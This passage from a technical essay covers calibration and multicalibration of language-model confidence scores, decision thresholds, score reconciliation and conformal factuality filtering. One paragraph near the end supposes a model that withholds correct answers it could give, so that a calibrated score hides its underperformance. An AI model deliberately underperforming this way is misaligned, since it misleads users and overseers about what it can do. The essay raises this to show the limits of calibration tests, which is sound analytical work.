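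Many real sequences should be easier than the worst case. Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues give an algorithm that starts with a coarse set of scores and splits a range in two only after using it so often that rounding causes more error than chance. If there are no groups and the model's accuracy is constant except for a few sudden changes that divide the sequence into *J* stretches, the total error is about √(*JT*). With five stretches and a million questions, the average error would be about 0.002. The algorithm does not need to know when the changes will come, and in the worst case its total error is still about *T*^(2/3).

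The rates are much worse when each outcome has many possible values, as in predicting the next token. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (2026) gives a worst-case total error of *T*^((*d*+1)/(*d*+2)) over *T* rounds for outcomes with *d* dimensions. A right-or-wrong outcome has one dimension, which gives *T*^(2/3) again. An outcome with ten possible values has nine dimensions, so reaching an average error of 0.1 would take about 100 billion rounds.

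### Passing the test without expertise

The algorithm of Gupta and colleagues needs only the group memberships, past scores and past outcomes. It uses neither medical knowledge nor the model's own confidence, yet its scores for medical answers will pass a multicalibration test. They would pass even if the algorithm were attached to a model whose stated confidence was random.

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proves that this problem extends beyond calibration. If a test gives a verdict after a fixed number of rounds, and a forecaster who reports the true probabilities would pass it, say, 95% of the time, then a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the process can also pass at least 95% of the time, whatever the outcomes. The proof again uses a minimax theorem: a forecaster who knew Nature's strategy could pass by reporting the true probabilities,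 so some randomised strategy passes against every strategy of Nature. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, point out that keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of all the tests it might face.

The theorem still allows some ways to detect expertise, such as limiting the forecaster's computation. Foster and Vohra describe a quick test in which the outcomes encode a large number followed by its factors. To pass without knowing the process, a forecaster would have to factor large numbers, which probably takes far more computation than running the test.

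Another approach is to compare forecasters. Cross-calibration checks whether each forecaster's scores are right given what the others reported, for example on the answers that one forecaster scored 0.8 and another scored 0.3. An uninformed forecaster cannot guarantee a pass, because it can't predict what an informed rival will report. But if none of the forecasters is informed, they can all pass with false forecasts.

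The Brier score also contains evidence of expertise. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two calibrated forecasters much like Dawid's, one always right about the rain and one always reporting 50%. The variance within level sets is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, measure expertise by this variance. They also describe a simple way to calibrate an expert without losing that expertise, by replacing each of the expert's scores with the average outcome so far when the expert gave that score. For a language model, the expert's score could be its stated confidence.

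### How much richer groups add

Requiring calibration on richer groups addresses part of the objection, because a forecaster can't meet that requirement without learning something about the sequence. Suppose a model's answers repeat a pattern of two wrong, then two right. A constant score of 0.5 is calibrated overall, and also on the odd-numbered and even-numbered questions separately. But it is miscalibrated on the questions that follow two wrong answers, because the model always gets those right. To be calibrated on that group, the forecaster has to learn this part of the pattern.

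Likewise, if academic citations and state capitals are groups, the forecaster can no longer report 0.8 for both. It may start with no information about the model, but it has to learn how accurate the model is on each group. What it learns is real information about the model, but it comes from the labels and does not show that the model can judge its own answers.

One could extend the class to every rule that a computer program can check. Foster and Vohra report a proof that some forecasting scheme still passes in the long run. They caution that calibration guarantees only that past forecasts will eventually match past outcomes, not that the next forecasts will be right. If an election makes many of a model's answers wrong overnight, the forecaster may be badly miscalibrated until enough outcomes have come in.

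The method in *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) explicitly aims to make predictions that will do well in hindsight on a given set of tests, rather than to guess what will happen. In one example, it predicts the next token of a text, and the tests are weighted sums of the numbers in an embedding of the preceding text. The average difference between real and simulated tokens on any such test shrinks as 1/√*T*, whatever the text. In another example, it imitates the output of a physical system without recovering the equations that govern it. Richer tests make the imitation closer, but only in the respects they measure.

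### Which uses of language models provide the feedback

All these guarantees require the forecaster to learn the correct answer after every round. Coding tasks come close to meeting this requirement when a program can run a full set of tests on each solution within seconds, and so do mathematical proofs written for a proof checker. Predicting the next token of an existing text also qualifies, because the text contains each outcome. Forecasts of elections or prices get reliable outcomes too, but often only after weeks or months, and the forecaster cannot use them to correct its scores in the meantime.

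These guarantees require feedback on whether each answer was right, which ordinary chatbot use does not provide. Most users never report whether an answer was right, and those who do are not a random sample. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers scored 0.8 are right, and that users report half of the errors but only 5% of the correct answers. The developer receives ten reports of errors and four of correct answers, so the answers appear to be only 29% accurate. An algorithm that learned from these reports would lower the score far below 0.8, even though 0.8 was accurate. An adversary could cause the same problem by sending false reports.

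A developer could instead have experts check a random 1% of the answers, chosen so that the adversary can't tell in advance which ones. A million questions would then give 10,000 outcomes, and the average error should be roughly what the theory gives for 10,000 rounds, about 0.05 rather than the 0.01 for a million. This could work for citations or drug doses, which experts can look up, but not for medical advice whose effects take years to appear or claims about obscure people that can't be checked against any available record.

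## What a user may conclude from a multicalibrated confidence score

If an audit has shown that a confidence score is multicalibrated, and a user's questions come from the population the audit covered, the user can follow a simple rule for deciding which answers to act on. No other rule based on the score alone does better. Conclusions about a single claim, or about the model that made it, are much harder to draw.

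### Acting when the score passes a threshold

Suppose that acting on a right answer gains one point, acting on a wrong one loses four, and ignoring an answer gains nothing. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, acting on it gains on average

*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4,

which is positive when *p* is above 0.8. The user should therefore act on answers scored above 0.8 and ignore those scored below it.

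Suppose that acting on a right answer gains 1 point, acting on a wrong one loses 4, and ignoring an answer gains nothing. The best rule based only on a calibrated score is then to act when the score is above 0.8. Such a rule cannot distinguish between answers with the same score. If a fraction *p* of them are right, acting on them gains 5*p* − 4 points each on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. Calibration means that *p* equals the score, so the threshold picks the better option at every score. The same argument applies within any group where the score is also calibrated. If medical questions are such a group, someone who asks only about medicine can use the same threshold.

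In the earlier example, every answer about state capitals or academic citations had a score of 0.8. A user who acted on all 1,000 answers would gain 800 points and lose 800. With scores of 0.95 for capitals and 0.65 for citations, the user would act only on the capitals and gain 475 − 4 × 25 = 375 points.

When the score is only approximately multicalibrated, a user who follows the threshold can lose up to five times the gap between score and accuracy. A tolerance of 0.001 allows a typical gap of 0.1 in a group with a tenth of the data, so the user could lose an average of half a point per answer in that group.

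An auditor who knows a user's costs can also test the payoff directly. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, compare the payoff a user would expect from the predictions with the payoff the user gets. They look for the range of expected payoffs with the largest total discrepancy. A small discrepancy means that users can recognise a poor payoff in advance, not that the payoff is good. For example, if every citation has a score of 0.65, this user can correctly decide not to act on any of them.

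### One score for users with different costs

The threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do the user compared with the benefit of a right one. If the harm equals the benefit, the threshold is 0.5, and if the harm is 19 times the benefit, the threshold is 0.95. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives medical examples. The same estimate of someone's chance of having an infectious disease could inform a decision about going for a walk or about working in a nursing home, where a mistake would be far more harmful.

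An omnipredictor is a predictor that can serve users with many different loss functions without retraining. Each user chooses an action by treating the prediction as the true probability. For every loss function in a chosen family, the result must be nearly as good as that of the best rule in a chosen class, even if that rule was picked specifically for that loss. This goes beyond the threshold argument because the competing rules can use the question and the answer as well as the score.

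*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) outlines a short proof for the case where a user only decides whether to act. The proof uses simulated outcomes, as outcome indistinguishability does, and considers an arbitrary competing rule in the class.

1. On the simulated outcomes, the score is the true probability, so the threshold does at least as well as the competing rule.
2. Because the score is calibrated, the threshold earns the same on the real outcomes as on the simulated ones.
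3. Because the score is multiaccurate, the competing rule also earns the same on both, since the answers it acts on form a group.

The threshold therefore does at least as well as the competing rule on the real outcomes.

The proof needs only calibrated multiaccuracy, but its conclusion is about all the answers together. In the history and chemistry example, the score was calibrated overall and multiaccurate, but answers scored 0.8 were right 90% of the time in history and 70% in chemistry. Suppose a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses three, which makes the threshold 0.75. Acting on the 200 answers scored 0.8 gains 60 points in history and loses 20 in chemistry. The total is a gain, but full multicalibration would also prevent the loss to a chemistry student, who would have done better here to ignore every answer.

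Gopalan and colleagues prove a similar result for users who choose an amount rather than yes or no, provided their losses are convex and do not change too sharply with the amount. The guarantee also holds within each group if the class includes every combination of a group and a competing rule, though the permitted error is again larger for smaller groups.

The usefulness of a multicalibrated score also depends on the class of functions used to define multicalibration. Suppose each answer has three yes-or-no features, all eight combinations are equally common, and an answer is right exactly when an even number of its features are present. No weighted sum of the features correlates with correctness, so a constant score of 0.5 is perfectly multicalibrated for the class of such sums. Yet the rule "predict that the answer is right if at least two features are present" is correct 75% of the time,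 while any rule based only on the constant score is correct half the time. Multicalibration for this class doesn't rule out such a gap because the better rule applies a cut-off to a weighted sum, and the class doesn't include cut-offs.

A developer may not need groups at all if the aim is only for users to do about as well as they would with any other correction that keeps the raw scores in the same order. According to *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025), isotonic regression achieves this for all users, however they weigh different errors, which makes its output an omnipredictor relative to those corrections. The method replaces each raw score with the accuracy observed at that score, then merges neighbouring scores whenever the higher one has the lower accuracy. The guarantee does not cover particular groups.

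### Predictions that are safe to treat as true

A user can safely act as if a prediction were correct when the predictions are calibrated. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) shows that a much weaker condition is enough when the set of users is known. For each user and action, the predictions only have to be right on average over the occasions when that user takes that action.

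For the user with a threshold of 0.8, this means two conditions, that the average score matches the accuracy among the answers the user acts on and that it does so among those the user ignores. The answers acted on all have scores of at least 0.8, so at least 80% of them are right, and ignoring them all would not have been better. Similarly, acting on all the ignored answers would have lost points. Three users with two actions each would require six conditions, however many different scores the program reports.

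The algorithm meets such conditions even when an adversary chooses the questions and outcomes, as long as it learns each outcome afterwards. The average error over the occasions when a user takes a given action shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of those occasions. The method also works for predicting many quantities at once, where the resources needed for full calibration grow exponentially with the number of quantities.

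However, this guarantee is weaker than multicalibration. Suppose a user acts on equal numbers of answers scored 0.8 and 0.9, and 70% of the first group and 100% of the second are right. The average score and the accuracy are both 85%, so the condition holds. But the user gains only a quarter of a point per answer, and would have gained twice as much in total by acting only on the answers scored 0.9. The developer must also know in advance how much users lose by acting on wrong answers, which is realistic for a hospital's own system but not for a public chatbot.

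### When two multicalibrated scores disagree

A multicalibrated score can be coarse, because it doesn't have to distinguish between answers that belong to the same groups. Two such scores can therefore give very different numbers for the same claim. In this invented example, the only group is academic citations, and the four kinds of citation are equally common.

| Kind of citation | Accuracy | Score A | Score B |
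|---|---|---|---|
| Older mathematics | 95% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Older biology | 65% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Recent mathematics | 65% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Recent biology | 35% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Score A depends only on the date and score B only on the subject. Both are perfectly calibrated on citations and have a Brier score of 0.205. A user who accepts only citations that score above 0.75 would accept a citation to a recent mathematics paper with score B but reject it with score A.

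Roth and colleagues use such disagreements to test the scores. On older biology, score A is 0.80 and score B is 0.50, so they cannot both match the measured accuracy. That accuracy is 65%, so both are off by 15 points. The procedure, called Reconcile, collects the cases where score A is noticeably higher than score B and the cases where it is noticeably lower. It then corrects whichever score has the largest error on one of these sets, weighted by the set's size, and repeats this until the scores agree on almost all cases.

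Here, four such corrections change both scores to 0.65 for older biology and recent mathematics, which lowers each Brier score to about 0.194. In general, suppose two scores differ by more than ε on a share α of the cases. One of the two sets then contains at least α/2 of all cases, and one of the scores has an average error of at least ε/2 there. Correcting it lowers its Brier score by at least

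(α/2)(ε/2)² = αε²/8.

The process must therefore end, for the same reason that patching does.

Roth and colleagues emphasise that scores can agree without being true. In the example, both scores are still 0.80 for older mathematics, where 95% of the citations are right, and 0.50 for recent biology, where 35% are. Both scores were calibrated before the corrections but no longer are, because older mathematics is now the only group at 0.80. Ordinary patching would find and correct these errors.

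Reconciliation needs fresh labelled answers, but the number needed doesn't depend on how complicated the scoring programs are. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it takes 1/(α³ε²) labelled answers to make the scores agree within ε on all but a share α of answers. Measuring the accuracy of a single group with a share α of the cases to within ε takes 1/(αε²). For agreement within 0.1 on 95% of answers, these formulas give 800,000 and 2,000. Checking 800,000 text answers is a lot of work, though many real disagreements should be easier to resolve than the worst case.

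A few disagreements will usually remain. Roth and colleagues suggest giving such cases extra attention, for example from a panel of experts, which is practical because they are rare. A user with two scores could check the claims on which they differ. Even close scores can lead to opposite actions, as 0.79 and 0.81 do for a user with a threshold of 0.8. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an extension by Du and colleagues that also makes the predictors agree on the best action.

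### Users who know something the groups omit

The threshold rule is best for someone who relies only on the score, but most users also have some knowledge of their own. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) assumes that a sensible user trusts an answer at least as much when the score or the user's own confidence is higher. It proves that in some cases, even with a perfectly calibrated score, every way of combining the two that fits this assumption leads to worse decisions than the best possible ones.

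This invented example shows how this can happen. Each row contains 100 answers, and the last column gives the total points from acting on all of them when each wrong answer loses four points.

| Score | User's own view | Accuracy | Points from acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Doubtful | 30% | −250 |
| 0.60 | Confident | 90% | +50 |
| 0.85 | Doubtful | 95% | +75 |
| 0.85 | Confident | 75% | −25 |

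The score is calibrated, and the user's confidence is informative. Answers are right 82.5% of the time when the user is confident in them and 62.5% of the time otherwise. But among the answers the user is confident in, those with the higher score are less accurate. This could happen if the user and the model share a popular misconception. Using the score alone gains 50 points. The best policy gains 125, but when the user is confident, it acts on answers scored 0.60 and ignores those scored 0.85. Without this reversal, the most a user can gain is 100 points.

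Multicalibration can solve the problem if the user's own confidence defines the groups. The corrected scores would be 0.30, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.75, and applying the ordinary threshold would gain all 125 points. To produce these scores, the program has to ask how confident the user is before it shows one. A developer can do this more easily for doctors using a diagnostic tool than for anonymous chatbot users.

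There is some experimental evidence that this helps. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, ran a card game with 703 people. Each participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, and stated a confidence. The participant then saw a program's probability of red and could change the guess. The program's probabilities were calibrated by design, but the researchers varied which cards people saw, so that participants' confidence and the program's probabilities were well aligned in some groups and poorly aligned in another.

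When the first guess was not the best, people in the better-matched groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the badly matched group. Another group played under the badly matched conditions, but with probabilities that the researchers had multicalibrated on participants' confidence. They used data from 302 other people to do this. The group's rate of best final guesses rose by about two points. The evidence for this gain was very strong when the first guess was already the best, but weak when it was not. The researchers expect a finer correction or more data to help more. The experiment supports the theory, but the gain from multicalibration was small, and the experiment used a simple game instead of a language model.

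### Many claims and one claim

The guarantee is most useful to someone who acts on many answers. With the same gains and losses, acting on 100 answers scored 0.9 gains 50 points on average, and the total will usually be within about 30 points of that if the errors are independent. Judging by the score alone, someone who acts on a single such answer has a one-in-ten chance of losing four points, with no later gains to offset the loss.

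The threshold may still be the best available guide to that one decision. However, 0.9 is the accuracy of a set of claims that includes this one, and another multicalibrated score could place the claim in a different set. When an error would do serious harm, as with a drug dose, checking the claim is better than comparing scores.

### The certified score and the model's own words

Suppose a model reports 99% confidence in every answer, and a separate program replaces this with 0.95 for answers about capitals and 0.65 for citations. If the corrected scores pass an audit, the audit certifies the model and the program together, but not the model's own 99% figure.

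Even if the model's stated confidence is well calibrated, it may not reflect what the model represents internally. Suppose the model's internal activations distinguish capitals from citations, but it states 80% for both. The stated confidence is calibrated over all the answers, yet it omits a difference that the model represents. A report can also match the model's internal estimate but be badly calibrated. For example, a model that has learned a popular misconception may represent a false claim as nearly certain and accurately report that certainty.

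Multicalibration rules out the constant 80% if capitals and citations are groups, but a multicalibrated score could still be either a sincere report or a correction learned from labels. Ghosh and colleagues found poor agreement between formats for stating confidence, which suggests that the formats did not all express the same internal estimate. Each format could still be calibrated if it were corrected separately.

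A user who only needs reliable odds does not need the score to match an internal estimate in the model. The proof that the threshold is best does not depend on where the score came from. A model that always overstates its confidence can still be useful if its scores are corrected, just as a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is useful with a correction table. Labelled answers can also show whether a score is calibrated, whereas testing whether it matches an internal estimate requires some way to identify that estimate. For a company that handles many similar questions and regularly checks a sample of the answers, I think this is reason enough to use the corrected score.

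Whether a confidence report reflects the model's own estimate matters more when conditions change, because a correction learned from old labels may then fail. A report based on that estimate might adapt better, though Kadavath and colleagues' trained predictor was poorly calibrated on new tasks. Users may also read the model's words instead of the score, and may be confused by "I am certain" beside a score of 0.65.

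Calibration concerns only the answers a model gives, which matters most to someone who wants to know whether the model is withholding information. Suppose a model could correctly answer 90% of the questions in some subject but gives wrong answers to a third of those, so that only 60% of its answers are right. A score of 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated and would give no sign that the model could have done better. Detecting the withheld answers would take a different kind of test.

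### Removing claims until the rest are correct

A reader who relies on every claim in a long answer needs all of them to be right, which is less likely than any one of them being right. If a biography contains 20 claims, each with a calibrated score of 0.95, and their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is about 36%. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, address this with conformal prediction, a family of methods that use labelled examples to guarantee a chosen success rate. Their method removes doubtful claims until the chance that all the remaining claims are correct reaches a chosen level.

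Suppose the target is 90% and people have checked every claim in 99 texts.

1. For each text, find its safe threshold, the lowest score at which removing all the claims below it leaves only correct ones.
2. Sort the 99 safe thresholds and take the 90th smallest.
3. In a new text, remove every claim that scores below this value.

If the new text comes from the same population, its safe threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the other 99. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th, in which case all the remaining claims are correct.

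Mohri and Hashimoto's method doesn't require calibrated scores. Poor scores only cause it to remove more correct claims, and a text with no claims left counts as a success. In tests on factual questions, biographies and mathematics problems, the method achieved correctness guarantees of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original text.

The basic method treats a text as correct if each of its claims is correct. This works better for a list of facts than for a chain of reasoning, where removing one step can leave a later one unsupported. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

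The guarantee is also an average over texts. Suppose three quarters of the filtered biographies are of well-known people and the rest are of obscure people. If 95% of the first group and 75% of the second are fully correct, the overall rate is 90%. Liu and Wu correct such differences by patching thresholds instead of scores. Their procedure starts with one threshold for everyone. It then repeatedly picks the group whose success rate is furthest from the target, weighted by group size, and recalculates that group's threshold from its own texts.

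For questions with a fixed list of possible answers, Noarov and colleagues connect the two approaches. They predict a probability for each option that is right on average over the questions where a user's chosen method keeps that option. If a user keeps three options with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 6%, the total is 96%. Over many questions, the share in which the right answer is among the kept options roughly matches the average of these totals. Several users can apply different methods to the same probabilities.

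Conformal guarantees fail in much the same way as multicalibration when the questions or claims change. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested this by having a language model rewrite claims into plausible false ones and adding them to the test texts but not to the calibration data. As these false claims made up more of the test texts, the share of filtered texts that were correct fell sharply below the target. Setting a very high target could raise that share, but only by removing much of the correct material too.

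Conformal filtering suits a reader who will use a whole text without checking it and can accept a shorter version. A score for each claim suits a reader who wants to choose which claims to check, or who can tolerate more or fewer errors than other readers, because filtering applies one standard to everyone and so discards claims that some readers could have used.
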